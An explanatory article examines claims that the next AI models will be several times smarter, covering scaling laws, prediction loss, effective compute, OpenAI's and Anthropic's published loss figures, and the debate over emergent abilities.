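# Claims that the next AI models will be several times smarter: how they are derived from scaling trends, and what a pattern-matching system would need to make them true

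## What the claim says and how the models are built

Large language models are computer programs that produce text. The best known product of this kind is ChatGPT, from the American company OpenAI. Companies periodically release a new generation, meaning a flagship model built on a new underlying base rather than an update to an existing model. Company leaders, investors and forecasters often say that the next generation will be much smarter than the last, and some say how many times smarter. They base these predictions on measurements showing that, for years, models built with more computing power have improved along fairly regular curves, which they extend into the future.

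Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said at Stanford University in 2024 that "GPT-5 is going to be a lot smarter than GPT-4" and that he expected the same of GPT-6 over GPT-5, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says GPT-4 is the dumbest AI model*. In June 2024, Masayoshi Son, who heads the Japanese investment group SoftBank, said AI could be "one to 10 times smarter than humans" by 2030 and "10,000 times smarter" by 2035, AI News (2024) reported. At the release of GPT-5.5 in 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki called recent progress "surprisingly slow" and promised "extremely significant improvements in the medium term", as quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI's chief scientist says AI progress has been "surprisingly slow"*. On 1 December 2026, Altman told an Amazon conference that OpenAI's next class of models would be the smartest thing humanity knows of, according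 to Deccan Chronicle's *AI Progress 'Astonishing', Driving 'New Renaissance'* (2026).

Of these speakers, only Son gives a factor. He compares AI with people, whereas Altman in 2024 compared one model with the next. The claim that "the next model will be several times smarter" combines Son's use of a factor with Altman's comparison between models.

The policy proposal *People must remain in control of the future*, published by OpenAI on 30 November 2026, relies on the same comparison. In it, Altman and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman ask AI companies to agree on limits to how smart superintelligence, meaning AI well beyond human ability, may become "relative to people". The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow, and a company would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. As a measure, they suggest perplexity, a score of how well a model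 predicts text, which they call their "closest approximation of model IQ". Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that they do not say where the first limit should be or who would check it. Limiting the gap between machines and people requires a scale that measures both, but perplexity compares one model with another. Using it to measure that gap would also require a human score on the same scale and a reason to think the scale tracks what makes a person clever.

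### Four meanings of "several times smarter"

A speaker who says "several times smarter" may have any of four measurements in mind.

One is compute, the amount of calculation used to train or run a model. Here the multiplier is literal, because calculations can be counted.

Another measure is prediction loss, the average error a model makes when it predicts text, where lower is better. Multipliers applied to loss tend to describe how fast it falls. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) reports that the loss of OpenAI's models has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. This could easily be mistaken for a claim about how intelligent the models are.

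A third candidate is test scores. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, its announcement, *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025), called the model "a significant leap in intelligence" and cited "state-of-the-art performance" in coding, mathematics, writing and other areas. OpenAI thus used high scores as a proxy for intelligence. The research group Epoch AI combines results from many tests into a single index, on which Google's Gemini 3 Pro scores about 154 and GPT-5.2 about 152.

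The last measure is useful output, which means completing longer tasks, or doing the same work faster or more cheaply. The evaluation group METR estimates the length of task a model can complete half the time, measured in the hours a skilled person would need. For recent models, that length has grown about tenfold a year, according to the post *METR Time Horizons*.

These measurements can disagree about the same models. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, by the blogger thezvi (2026), finds little difference between OpenAI's published losses for GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, models almost three years apart. Altman's 2024 forecast would therefore have disappointed anyone who took "a lot smarter" to mean "much better at predicting text", but not anyone who took it to mean higher test scores. Figures from OpenAI's rival Anthropic, listed by the Japanese site oaoage in *Anthropic の研究*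 (2026), show the disagreement more clearly. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 have almost equal losses, but they score 127 and 149 on Anthropic's own capability index.

The meaning of "intelligence" can easily shift within an argument without anyone noticing. Altman's essay *Three Observations*, quoted in Brock's *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity* (2026), is an example. Altman first says that a model's intelligence "roughly equals the log of the resources used to train and run it". By this rule, ten times the resources adds one step of intelligence and a hundred times adds two. He then says that "the socioeconomic value of linearly increasing intelligence is super-exponential in nature", so each added step is worth far more than the one before. Together, these claims imply that a large multiple of compute produces an even larger multiple of economic value. That follows only if "intelligence" means the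 same thing in both claims, but the first uses it for the logarithm of resources and the second for something customers pay for, and no measurement connects the two.

In 2017, Son moved directly from intelligence to computing power. Pressman (2017) reports in *Computers Will Be Smarter Than People In 30 Years, SoftBank CEO Says* that Son predicted a computer would have an IQ 1,000 times that of the average human within thirty years, then immediately talked about the computing power in a pair of sneakers.

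### How a language model works

Following the sentence "I really like chocolate" through a model helps show what these metrics measure. The machine-learning author Raschka (2026) uses this example to explain prediction loss in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*.

Software first cuts the sentence into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list. OpenAI's lists have had roughly 100,000 to 200,000 entries. Suppose our sentence becomes four tokens, one for each word. The model receives the four entry numbers, not the letters, and looks up a long row of numbers that represents each token.

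Those rows go into a neural network, a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters, arranged in layers. Each layer multiplies its inputs by its parameters, adds up the results, applies a simple non-linear step and passes its output to the next layer. What the network can do with the word "chocolate" depends on the values of its parameters, because nobody writes rules about chocolate into it.

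Nearly all large language models are based on the transformer, a neural network design that researchers at Google introduced in 2017. Its characteristic part is attention, a calculation that lets each position in the text draw on earlier ones. At the position of "like", the network computes a score for "I", for "really" and for "like" itself, converts the scores into shares that add up to one (say 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5), and blends information from the three positions in those shares. It does this many times in every layer, with different parameters each time. After the last layer, the network produces a probability for every token on the list. "Chocolate" might get 5 percent, "this" 8 percent, and "carburettor" almost nothing. To write text, the program picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the end and runs the network again. The number of layers is fixed, so in the standard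 design a hard token gets no more passes through the network than an easy one.

Before training, the parameters are random and so are the predictions. Pretraining is the first and usually the largest stage of training, in which developers run the network over an enormous body of text and have it predict each next token. They take the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave each token that actually came next, then average the results to get the loss. Suppose that, for the sentence "I really like chocolate", the model gives "really" a probability of 0.02 after "I", "like" 0.20 after "I really", and "chocolate" 0.05 after "I really like". The negative logarithms are 3.91, 1.61 and 3.00, so the loss on this sentence is their average, 2.84. An automatic procedure then adjusts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have made the loss smaller. If later training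 raises the probability of "chocolate" to 0.10 and leaves the others unchanged, the loss drops to 2.61. Many rounds of this process produce the base model.

"Cross-entropy loss" and "log-perplexity" are both names for the average just described, and perplexity is e raised to that power. The loss depends on how the software splits text into tokens. If a different list of tokens splits "chocolate" in two, the average for the same sentence covers four predictions instead of three, and the loss changes. This dependence is one of thezvi's two objections to using loss as a common measure across companies.

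*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) describes the same process as training a compressor. The two descriptions are equivalent because storing a token with probability *p* takes about −log₂ *p* bits, so better predictions let text be stored in less space. "Chocolate" takes 4.3 bits at a probability of 0.05 and 3.3 bits at 0.10. On this view, the intelligence comes from the compressor, and the techniques developers add afterwards mostly harness it.

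All of this takes compute, which engineers count in floating-point operations, or FLOP, each a single addition or multiplication of two numbers. By a common estimate, training takes about six FLOP per parameter for each token. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on our four-token sentence would therefore take about 2.4 trillion operations, and pretraining runs use trillions of tokens.

A base model continues text. If it is asked how many letters there are in "I really like chocolate", it may well produce three more questions of the same sort, because such questions often came in lists in its training text. Developers therefore train it further, and the part of this training that matters most here is reinforcement learning, or RL. The model writes many attempts at a task and a program scores them, in this case by checking for the answer 20. If five of sixteen attempts give that answer,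 the training adjusts the parameters to make the kind of text in those five more likely. The same method, applied to millions of programming and mathematics tasks, has produced models that write long chains of intermediate steps before they answer.

Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, stresses in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that pretraining loss does not depend on the RL stage at all. A company can thus train the same base model to solve many more problems without changing its published loss. This would explain a pair like GPT-4o and o3. In Raschka's rough division, pretraining gives the model knowledge, later training lets it access that knowledge, and the surrounding software lets it apply that knowledge.

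A benchmark is a fixed set of test tasks with a scoring rule. For example, a benchmark could consist of five hundred letter-counting questions, scored by the share of correct answers. Most real benchmarks are harder but have the same form, and the score always depends on which questions the designers chose.

### The chain from compute to "times smarter"

The usual argument for a much smarter next generation begins with a company that knows roughly how much more compute it will have. The company uses scaling laws, which are formulas fitted to earlier training runs, to estimate how far the extra compute should reduce prediction loss. Because lower loss has gone along with higher benchmark scores, it expects scores to rise. People making the argument then treat those scores as amounts of intelligence and assume that the same relationships will hold for a model that does not exist yet.

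Pachocki reasons this way when he expects "further transformative capabilities" at a loss somewhat below any that OpenAI has reported, as overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) summarises. He bases this on the record. As OpenAI's losses fell, its models gained fluent conversation, then expert-level cybersecurity, and most recently results on open problems in mathematics (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on the dangers of AI, answered that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss (reprinted by thezvi). Both can be right, because the record is a fair reason to expect something new with the next drop in loss, but is much less useful for predicting what that will be or how many times better it will make the model.

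The steps also need different kinds of evidence. An experiment can show whether more compute lowers the loss, but whether 154 points represents more intelligence than 127, and by what factor, is a question about measurement that more computing power won't resolve. RL complicates the chain further because it raises scores by a route other than lowering the loss.

A separate question is what a transformer trained in this way can do at all. In the letter-count example, one model might answer 20 because its training data contained that sentence, or very similar ones, with the answer. Critics usually use "pattern matching" to mean this kind of reliance on similarity to training examples. Another model might apply a counting procedure that works equally well on a string of nonsense. Both models would get the same score on a benchmark of familiar sentences, and a curve drawn through such scores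 would rise in the same way for both. Whether the next generation will be several times better at unfamiliar work depends heavily on which kind of model the curve describes.

Some researchers, including Yann LeCun, regard language models as a dead end and want different architectures. Altman, speaking at Stanford again in 2026, called betting against further scaling "quite misguided", according to The Decoder's *Sam Altman says a whole generation of researchers held AI back*, and pointed to a mathematical conjecture that an OpenAI model had disproved. This example supports his view because no copy of the answer existed for the model to match. But he also granted that language models "seem much worse than people" on very long tasks that call for a lot of judgment. For those tasks, it is much harder to write a program that checks whether the model has succeeded.

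## From computing power to better prediction

Prediction loss is the one result of a new training run that a company can estimate in advance with some confidence. Kaplan sees several drawbacks in using loss to set limits on AI, but values it for planning because it lets researchers forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. The usual scaling law behind these forecasts has five fitted numbers.

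### The loss that training can remove

Better training lowers the loss, which is the average negative logarithm from the chocolate example. The loss can't reach zero on real text because people's writing isn't completely predictable.

Suppose that "I really like" is followed by "it" half of the time, "this" a quarter of the time and "chocolate" a quarter of the time. A model that gives each of these words a probability of one third has an average loss of 1.10 at this position. A model that has learned the true frequencies has an average loss of 0.5 × 0.69 + 0.25 × 1.39 + 0.25 × 1.39 = 1.04. No model that sees only these three words can have a lower average loss. The 1.04 is irreducible loss, and the other 0.06 is reducible loss, which training could remove.

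Nobody knows the true frequencies for all text, so researchers estimate the floor. They train models of many sizes, plot the losses and extend the curve to see where it levels off.

### The scaling law

The usual formula for that curve is

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

where L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the irreducible loss. The term A/N^a is the extra loss that comes from having a limited number of parameters, since a small network has little room for rare facts and fine distinctions. B/D^b is the extra loss that comes from having a limited amount of text to learn from. Both terms shrink as the model and its training data grow. A and B set how large they are to begin with, and the exponents a and b set how quickly they shrink.

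Jared Kaplan and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, made such formulas popular with *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). They trained transformers with up to 1.5 billion parameters and plotted the loss against model size, data and compute on logarithmic axes. The points fell close to straight lines, some of which held over more than seven powers of ten. Their simplest formulas set no minimum above zero for the loss, although the researchers expected the lines to flatten eventually. They also recommended that a developer with ten times the compute should make the model about 5.5 times larger and train it on only 1.8 times as many tokens.

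Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind overturned that advice in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022). They trained more than 400 models and concluded that parameters and tokens should grow in equal proportion. To check this, they built Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. It used about as much compute as DeepMind's earlier Gopher, which had four times the parameters but was trained on only 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla predicted text better and beat Gopher on most benchmarks. The 2020 results had followed fairly straight lines, but the experiments behind them didn't adjust the training schedule to the length of each run, which made large models trained on little data look like the better use of compute.

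The DeepMind team estimated the five numbers as E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28. Two years later, in *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu and colleagues at Epoch AI tried to reproduce the estimate. They recovered the data points from a chart in DeepMind's paper, fitted the formula again and got different numbers. They also showed that the original margins of error were implausibly narrow, because margins that tight would have required more than 600,000 training runs and DeepMind had probably done fewer than 500.

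### What ten times the compute buys

Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so the compute C for N parameters and D tokens is roughly 6 × N × D. With C fixed, a larger model leaves less compute for training on more text. The best split is where a × A/N^a equals b × B/D^b, since shifting a little compute either way no longer helps. If developers keep to this split as C grows, the two penalties, A/N^a and B/D^b, stay in the same ratio and both shrink in proportion to C^−k, where k = ab/(a + b).

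With the 2022 exponents, k is 0.34 × 0.28 / 0.62, or about 0.154. Ten times the compute multiplies the reducible loss by 10^−0.154, which is 0.70, so it removes about 30 percent. Halving the reducible loss takes 2^(1/0.154) times the compute, or about 90 times. Halving it again takes another factor of 90, for a total of more than 8,000 times the original compute.

The 2024 re-fit is more favourable to anyone buying compute, but leaves less to buy:

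| Fit | E | a | b | Chinchilla's reducible loss | Removed by 10 times the compute | Compute needed to halve it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 1.69 | 0.34 | 0.28 | 0.25 | 30% | about 90 times |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 1.82 | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.16 | 34% | about 50 times |

Although these two fits use largely the same experiments, their estimates of Chinchilla's reducible loss differ by more than a third. The irreducible loss is hard to estimate because no training run comes close to it.

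For Chinchilla, with its 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, the 2022 formula gives a loss of 1.69 + 0.08 + 0.16, or about 1.94. If ten times the compute were used to increase both the model and the data by a factor of about 3.2, the loss would drop to 1.86. That would cut the reducible part of the loss by almost 30 percent, but the total by less than 4 percent.

A loss of 1.94 means that the model gives the correct next token a probability of 14.4 percent on geometric average (e^−1.94). At 1.86, the probability is 15.5 percent. The change looks just as modest when measured by compression. Chinchilla would need about 2.79 bits to encode each token, and its successor 2.69. *Compression and Intelligence* (Greene, 2026) explains that standard coding methods come very close to these limits in practice.

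A small drop in average prediction error can still matter, because it can hide a large improvement on harder tokens. Most tokens are easy, such as the second half of a common phrase, and a model of moderate size already predicts them well. The remaining gains have to come from harder ones, like the result of a calculation or the name of the murderer at the end of a detective story. The formula contains only the average error, so it can't show which tokens improved.

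Companies also depart from the best split on purpose. Suppose a developer keeps Chinchilla's compute but trains a model one tenth the size on ten times as much text. The loss rises by only 0.02 according to the 2022 numbers, or 0.06 according to the re-fit, and the model is about ten times cheaper to run afterwards. When millions of people use a model every day, the savings often justify the higher loss. A commercial model may therefore have a higher loss than the formula gives for the best split at the same training compute.

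### Effective compute

Each set of fitted numbers applies only to one way of training. If developers improve the network's design or clean up the training text, the same compute produces a lower loss, and the whole curve shifts. Forecasters treat such improvements as extra compute. If a new method needs only a third of the compute to match an old one, they count that as a threefold gain in efficiency and multiply the actual compute by three to get the effective compute.

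Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, uses invented figures to show how a company might do the calculation. The company trains a model with 10^25 FLOP in 2025, and another with 3 × 10^25 FLOP and better methods in 2026. It finds from the scaling curve for its 2025 methods that they would have needed 10^26 FLOP to match the new model. The efficiency gain is 10^26 divided by 3 × 10^25, or a little over three. Effective compute has grown tenfold in a year, with roughly equal contributions from more computation and better methods.

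Because the gains multiply, forecasters like to count them in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten, which they can add up. The best-known example is *Situational Awareness* (2024), a series of essays by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. He estimated that physical compute grew by 3.5 to 4 orders of magnitude between GPT-2 in 2019 and GPT-4 in 2023, because companies spent more money on better chips. He put the gain from better algorithms at another one or two. For the four years to the end of 2027, he expected two to three orders of magnitude from compute and one to three from algorithms. His best guess for the total was about five, or a factor of 100,000. He compared the step from GPT-2 to GPT-4 with the difference between a preschooler and a clever high-school student, and argued that a similar number of orders of magnitude should produce another jump of that size.

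With the 2022 exponents, increasing effective compute by five orders of magnitude, or a factor of 100,000, would cut the reducible loss by a factor of about six, to about 17 percent of its starting value. Three orders of magnitude, the low end of Aschenbrenner's range, would leave 35 percent, and six would leave 12 percent. The forecast's comparisons to a preschooler or a student come from an analogy with earlier models, not from these figures, and the scaling law can't confirm them.

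Epoch AI's estimates support his growth rates, at least up to 2024. The group found that the compute used in the largest training runs was growing four to five times a year, and attributed more than half of this growth to rising budgets. In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), Ho and colleagues estimated that the compute needed to reach a given loss halves about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. This is an efficiency gain of about 2.8 times a year, with a range of 1.8 to 5.3. Multiplying the central figures gives about thirteenfold annual growth in effective compute, slightly more than one order of magnitude.

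Newer information suggests that the mix of physical compute and efficiency has changed. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, said in December 2026 that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, used less than 10^26 FLOP each, and many used far less, according to the Chinese outlet 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). Epoch AI put GPT-4, from March 2023, at about 2 × 10^25. Three years of growth at four to five times a year would have taken the largest runs to around 2 × 10^27, about twenty times the limit McCandlish gave for most of the Claude models. Other companies may have trained larger models. But a forecast of Anthropic's progress that extended the trend in physical compute would have greatly overestimated the compute and credited far too little of the progress to efficiency.

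### Better data or better models

Those efficiency gains are loosely called "algorithmic progress", though they usually include improvements to the training text. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, tried to separate the effect of better text from that of better algorithms. They took published recipes for building and training models, and public collections of training text, from 2019 to 2025. The recipes run from GPT-2 to OLMo 2, an openly documented model, and include many changes to the network and the training procedure. The earliest text collection is OpenWebText, about nine billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The later ones draw on scrapes of the whole web, and their makers trained separate programs to pick out the pages most likely to improve a model.

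Patel and Han then trained models on different combinations, such as an old recipe with new text. They compared the models by their average score on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice questions, rather than by loss, because a model tends to have a lower loss on text that resembles its training data. From the scores, they calculated how much compute each improvement saved. Over the six years, better data made training 12.0 times more efficient and better recipes made it 3.7 times more efficient. The two gains hardly depended on each other, since adding the separate effects of data and recipe explained 88 percent of the variation in scores.

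Together, the gains multiply to about 44-fold over six years, or slightly less than a doubling each year. At the 2.8-fold annual rate that Ho and colleagues estimated, the gain would have been about 500-fold. The measures and periods differ, but the most obvious reason for the gap is the size of the training runs. Patel and Han's largest runs used 10^19 FLOP, enough for a model of about 300 million parameters at Chinchilla's ratio of text to parameters, while GPT-4 used about two million times as much computation.

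Both halves of their result could change at that size. A small model has little capacity, so training it on good text matters a great deal, whereas a large one can absorb a lot of mediocre text and still benefit. Very strict filtering can even hurt a large model, because it leaves so little text that the developer has to repeat it many times. Patel and Han argue that the main achievement of changes to the model was to make large runs possible at all. Long runs on thousands of chips tend to become unstable or run out of memory, and many changes to network design are meant to prevent this. Tests with small models show little benefit from such changes, because small models don't have those problems.

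### Gains that appear only at large scale

Some improvements do little for a small model and a lot for a large one. Davidson's example is the mixture of experts, a design that divides part of the network into many blocks and uses only a few of them for each token. He supposes, again with invented numbers, that it saves 10 percent of the compute in a run of 10^20 FLOP but makes a run of 10^25 FLOP four times as efficient.

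In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach and colleagues found evidence that the measured gain from a better algorithm can depend on the size of the model used to test it. Earlier estimates had credited algorithms with a 22,000-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. The team tested the main innovations on small models and added estimates from other research, but could explain less than a hundredfold gain. Most of the rest came from replacing an older design, the LSTM, with the transformer. The two designs have different exponents in their scaling laws, so the transformer's advantage grows with compute.

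This is a problem for forecasts that add up orders of magnitude. Aschenbrenner's sum counts compute and algorithms separately, as if a company could have either without the other. If the value of an algorithm depends on compute, then some of the growth under "algorithms" happened only because budgets grew, and it would slow down if they stopped growing. To measure how much, Davidson proposes that a company train a small version of its 2026 model with the 2025 budget and compare the result with the old curve. In his hypothetical example, the gain falls from a little over 3 to 2.5. He expects the real difference to be small for companies that update their measurements every few months, since compute doesn't grow much in that time, and he asks them to publish the data. The difference is clearly not small for estimates that span a decade, like the 22,000-fold figure.

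### OpenAI's loss series

Outsiders had to test all this on small or openly published models until 22 November 2026, when Pachocki released the losses of OpenAI's own models. The series covers 13 models since GPT-3.5. OpenAI tested them all on the same held-out set, made up of its own code that it had kept out of training. Code is more predictable than ordinary prose, which is one reason these losses are so much lower than Chinchilla's.

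The table shows some of the figures, as overfeed.news and oaoage list them, with two conversions that make them easier to read:

| Model | Loss | Typical probability of the correct token | Bits per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% | 1.43 |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% | 1.31 |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 40% | 1.30 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 42% | 1.26 |
| A recent model with major results in mathematics | 0.76 | 47% | 1.10 |
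| Where Pachocki expects further transformative abilities | 0.68–0.70 | 50–51% | 0.98–1.01 |

The typical probability of the correct token rose from 37 percent for the model behind the original ChatGPT to 47 percent for one that does original mathematics. This 1.3-fold increase doesn't measure how much smarter the second model is. Part of the difference between the models also comes from reinforcement learning, which these losses don't reflect.

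Cotra, Denain and Tom Cunningham, writing for METR, fitted two straight lines to the series, with a break at the date that best suited the data, February 2026. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year before the break and by about 0.156 a year after it, or 7.1 times as fast. They left OpenAI's newest internal model out of the fit.

The number seven depends heavily on the slow period, when the loss didn't fall steadily. Most of the early drop came between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which OpenAI released within four months of each other. The loss then stayed almost level until the end of 2025, except for GPT-4.5, an unusually large model released in February 2025. thezvi notes that GPT-5.5, from 2026, has about the same loss as GPT-4.5, so some of the recent fall only brought OpenAI's main line of models to a level the company had already reached through size alone. From GPT-4 to the model at 0.76, the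 loss fell by an average of about 0.04 a year. From GPT-4.5, it fell by about 0.07 a year. Both rates are faster than the slow line and much slower than the steep one.

### Why the loss began to fall faster

The simplest explanation is that OpenAI had fallen behind on pretraining and then caught up. A LessWrong user makes this case in *gw's Shortform* (2026) and calls it the hypothesis that others have to beat. By this account, OpenAI failed to scale up its pretraining for about two years, then finished a base model known internally as Spud around March 2026. Greg Brockman described Spud as two years of research coming to fruition at once. OpenAI had meanwhile acquired far more computing power than its pretraining runs were using, so it could follow Spud with several larger runs. The five or six months between Spud and GPT-6.2 are also enough for another large run, which takes three to four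 months by outside estimates.

The account fits the timing and the long flat stretch well, but it doesn't cover a drop in loss at Anthropic. Anthropic published its own losses in December 2026, and its internal model from November has a much lower loss than the models before it, as 机器之心 reports. A backlog at OpenAI can't explain that drop, although only the slopes of the two companies' curves are comparable, because Anthropic measures on its own code. Still, this is a single model, and Anthropic may have made a large run of its own at about the same time.

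The catching-up explanation relies partly on more compute, and the scaling law gives a rough estimate of how much effective compute OpenAI would have needed to lower the loss from 0.91, close to where its models still stood in late 2025, to 0.76. The estimate depends on the irreducible loss of OpenAI's code, which no one outside the company knows. With the 2022 exponents, OpenAI would have needed about 3 times as much effective compute if the irreducible loss is zero, 19 times if it is 0.5, and 74 times if it is 0.6. These figures are only illustrations, because the exponents come from ordinary text and may be different for code. But at the earlier growth rate of about thirteen times a year, OpenAI's effective compute would have grown by a factor of 74 in under two years. A company that had missed two years of normal progress could therefore produce a drop of this size by catching up, without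 any increase in the underlying speed of research.

AI-assisted research is the explanation with the largest consequences, because better models could speed up the work on their successors. The best evidence for it is METR's study of Anthropic's progress. METR estimated that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI doing research was probably responsible for most of the increase. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, sees this as a sign that AI could soon improve itself without people ("RSI" stands for recursive self-improvement). Patel and Han add a reason to expect an effect on pretraining in particular. They cite the researcher Ryan Greenblatt's observation that much of the past work on training data consisted of trying different mixtures and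 checking the results, which AI systems could do in large quantities.

AI assistance may well have contributed at OpenAI too. But METR estimates a doubling for Anthropic, on a scale that includes gains from reinforcement learning, while the improvement in OpenAI's loss sped up sevenfold. Unless AI helped OpenAI far more than it helped Anthropic, something else must explain most of the change.

Finally, the bend in the curve may be partly an artefact of the measurement. Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who writes about AI scaling, has raised this concern, partly because OpenAI measured the loss on code and recent models train on more code than older ones did. Recent models would then improve faster on this test than on text in general. thezvi doubts that an artefact explains the curve, but notes that OpenAI admits its held-out set is small.

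*At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* offers some evidence against Ord's point. Ivanov calculated the losses of the base models behind 19 openly available reasoning models on three collections of text: web pages, code and a mixture of other material. All of the text was newer than the models' training data. Models that did well on one collection generally did well on the others, and his results barely changed when he switched collections, which makes it less likely that the choice of code matters much. But the correlations were sometimes weaker for individual datasets, and OpenAI used only one. His models also come from other developers, who may not have shifted towards code as OpenAI did.

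A change in how OpenAI splits text could also have distorted the curve. For GPT-4o, the company doubled the list of tokens it had used for GPT-4, to about 200,000. A longer list tends to cover the same text with fewer tokens. Suppose it needs 5 percent fewer for OpenAI's code. A model that compresses the code as well as GPT-4 would then have a loss of 0.96 per token instead of 0.91, because it spreads the same number of bits over fewer tokens. A model that compresses it 5 percent better would appear not to have improved. thezvi mentions the concern that OpenAI may not have corrected for this. If it didn't, the models from 2024 and 2025 were better than they look, and the flat part of the curve is too flat. The steep part would remain, since those models came well after the switch, but the speed-up would be smaller than sevenfold.

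The evidence favours a real and large improvement in OpenAI's pretraining, mostly from catching up and using more compute. AI-assisted research probably played a smaller part, and measurement problems may have exaggerated the contrast with earlier years. The next few models should help to separate these explanations. If catching up was the main cause, the loss should soon fall more slowly again as the backlog runs out. If AI is speeding up the research, the loss should keep falling at the new rate or faster. OpenAI could settle part of the question now by plotting the losses in its chart against training compute instead of date, as Raschka would like. This would show whether its models have moved along an existing scaling curve or onto a better one.

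## From better prediction to success at tasks

Customers want to know whether a model can do tasks such as repairing their software. Predicting this from a forecast of the model's loss requires a second curve, which relates loss to success at a task. This curve is far less regular than the scaling law, and its shape differs from task to task.

### How a smooth fall in loss can produce a jump

Take a task with one acceptable answer, such as the product of two large numbers, and suppose the answer is k tokens long. The model succeeds only if it writes every token correctly. Its chance of doing so is the product of the probabilities it gives to the k tokens in turn. Since the loss is the average negative logarithm of those probabilities, the product equals

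P(success) = e^(−k × L)

where L is the loss on the tokens of the answer alone. Suppose that every tenfold increase in compute halves L, which is faster than the loss on ordinary text falls:

| Compute | Loss on the answer | 1-token answer | 10-token answer | 50-token answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 45% | 0.03% | almost 0 |
| 10 | 0.4 | 67% | 1.8% | almost 0 |
| 100 | 0.2 | 82% | 14% | 0.005% |
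| 1,000 | 0.1 | 90% | 37% | 0.7% |
| 10,000 | 0.05 | 95% | 61% | 8% |
| 100,000 | 0.025 | 98% | 78% | 29% |

The loss falls the same way in every column. Success on the short answer rises gradually and levels off. Success on the ten-token answer follows an S-curve, and success on the fifty-token answer stays flat while compute increases a thousandfold, then rises sharply. Someone who tested only the first four models on fifty-token answers would probably conclude that more compute doesn't help.

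Multiple-choice tests distort the curve in another way. The usual scoring rule gives a point if the correct option has the highest probability of the four, and nothing otherwise. Suppose the correct option rises from 10 to 20 to 30 percent while the most probable wrong one stays at 28. The model gets nothing at 10 or 20 percent and a full point at 30. Loss depends only on the probability of the correct option, so it can fall while the score gets worse. If the correct option goes from 20 to 30 percent but a wrong one goes from 15 to 35, the model's loss improves but it no longer gets the point.

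A model's abilities can also jump while barely changing its average loss. If one token in 10,000 of the test text is the result of a calculation, and a model suddenly learns to calculate, its loss on those tokens might drop from 2.3 to 0.05. The average loss would then fall by about 0.0002, too little to notice on a chart. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud and colleagues, 2023) builds on this idea. It proposes that a network learns skills in separate chunks, the most frequently useful first, and that the sum of very many small jumps looks like a smooth power law.

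### The dispute over emergent abilities

Wei and colleagues (2022) started the debate with *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. They called an ability emergent if larger models have it, smaller models lack it, and nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. They collected dozens of examples. GPT-3 models scored close to zero on a set of arithmetic problems until they reached about 2 × 10^22 FLOP of training compute, then improved sharply. On a test that asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, GPT-3 and Chinchilla did no better than chance at any size, but Google's much larger PaLM scored above chance.

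These results worried people who study the risks of AI, because a dangerous ability might arrive in the same way. They also encouraged people who expected large improvements from the next model, since a lack of progress on a task so far was no evidence that the next model would not improve either.

In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) at Stanford University argued that the jumps came mostly from the scoring rules. In BIG-Bench, a large public collection of tasks, more than 92 percent of the reported emergent abilities appeared under two rules: a point for an exactly matching answer, or a point for ranking the correct option first. When they scored GPT-3's arithmetic by how many tokens someone would have to change to correct each answer, the scores improved steadily instead of jumping. With more test questions, they also showed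 that the smaller models' accuracy was above chance. They then deliberately produced "emergent abilities" in ordinary image-processing networks by choosing a strict enough rule.

Wei and colleagues had seen part of this. They reported that on some tasks, small models gave the right answers steadily higher probabilities as they grew, while their accuracy stayed at chance. But the researchers pointed out that no one can tell from this at what scale accuracy will start to rise.

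The Stanford argument explains many of the jumps, as the ten-token column above illustrates, but it matters less to someone who wants to use the model. A bank can't use a sum with only nine of its ten digits correct, so exact match may be the rule that matters in practice, and under that rule the ability does arrive quickly. The choice of metric also doesn't explain every case. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du and colleagues trained models of several sizes on different amounts of the same data and compared them at equal loss. On some benchmarks, including a broad exam and a set of school mathematics problems, the models performed at chance until their loss fell below about 2.2. The threshold remained when the researchers used continuous scoring rules.

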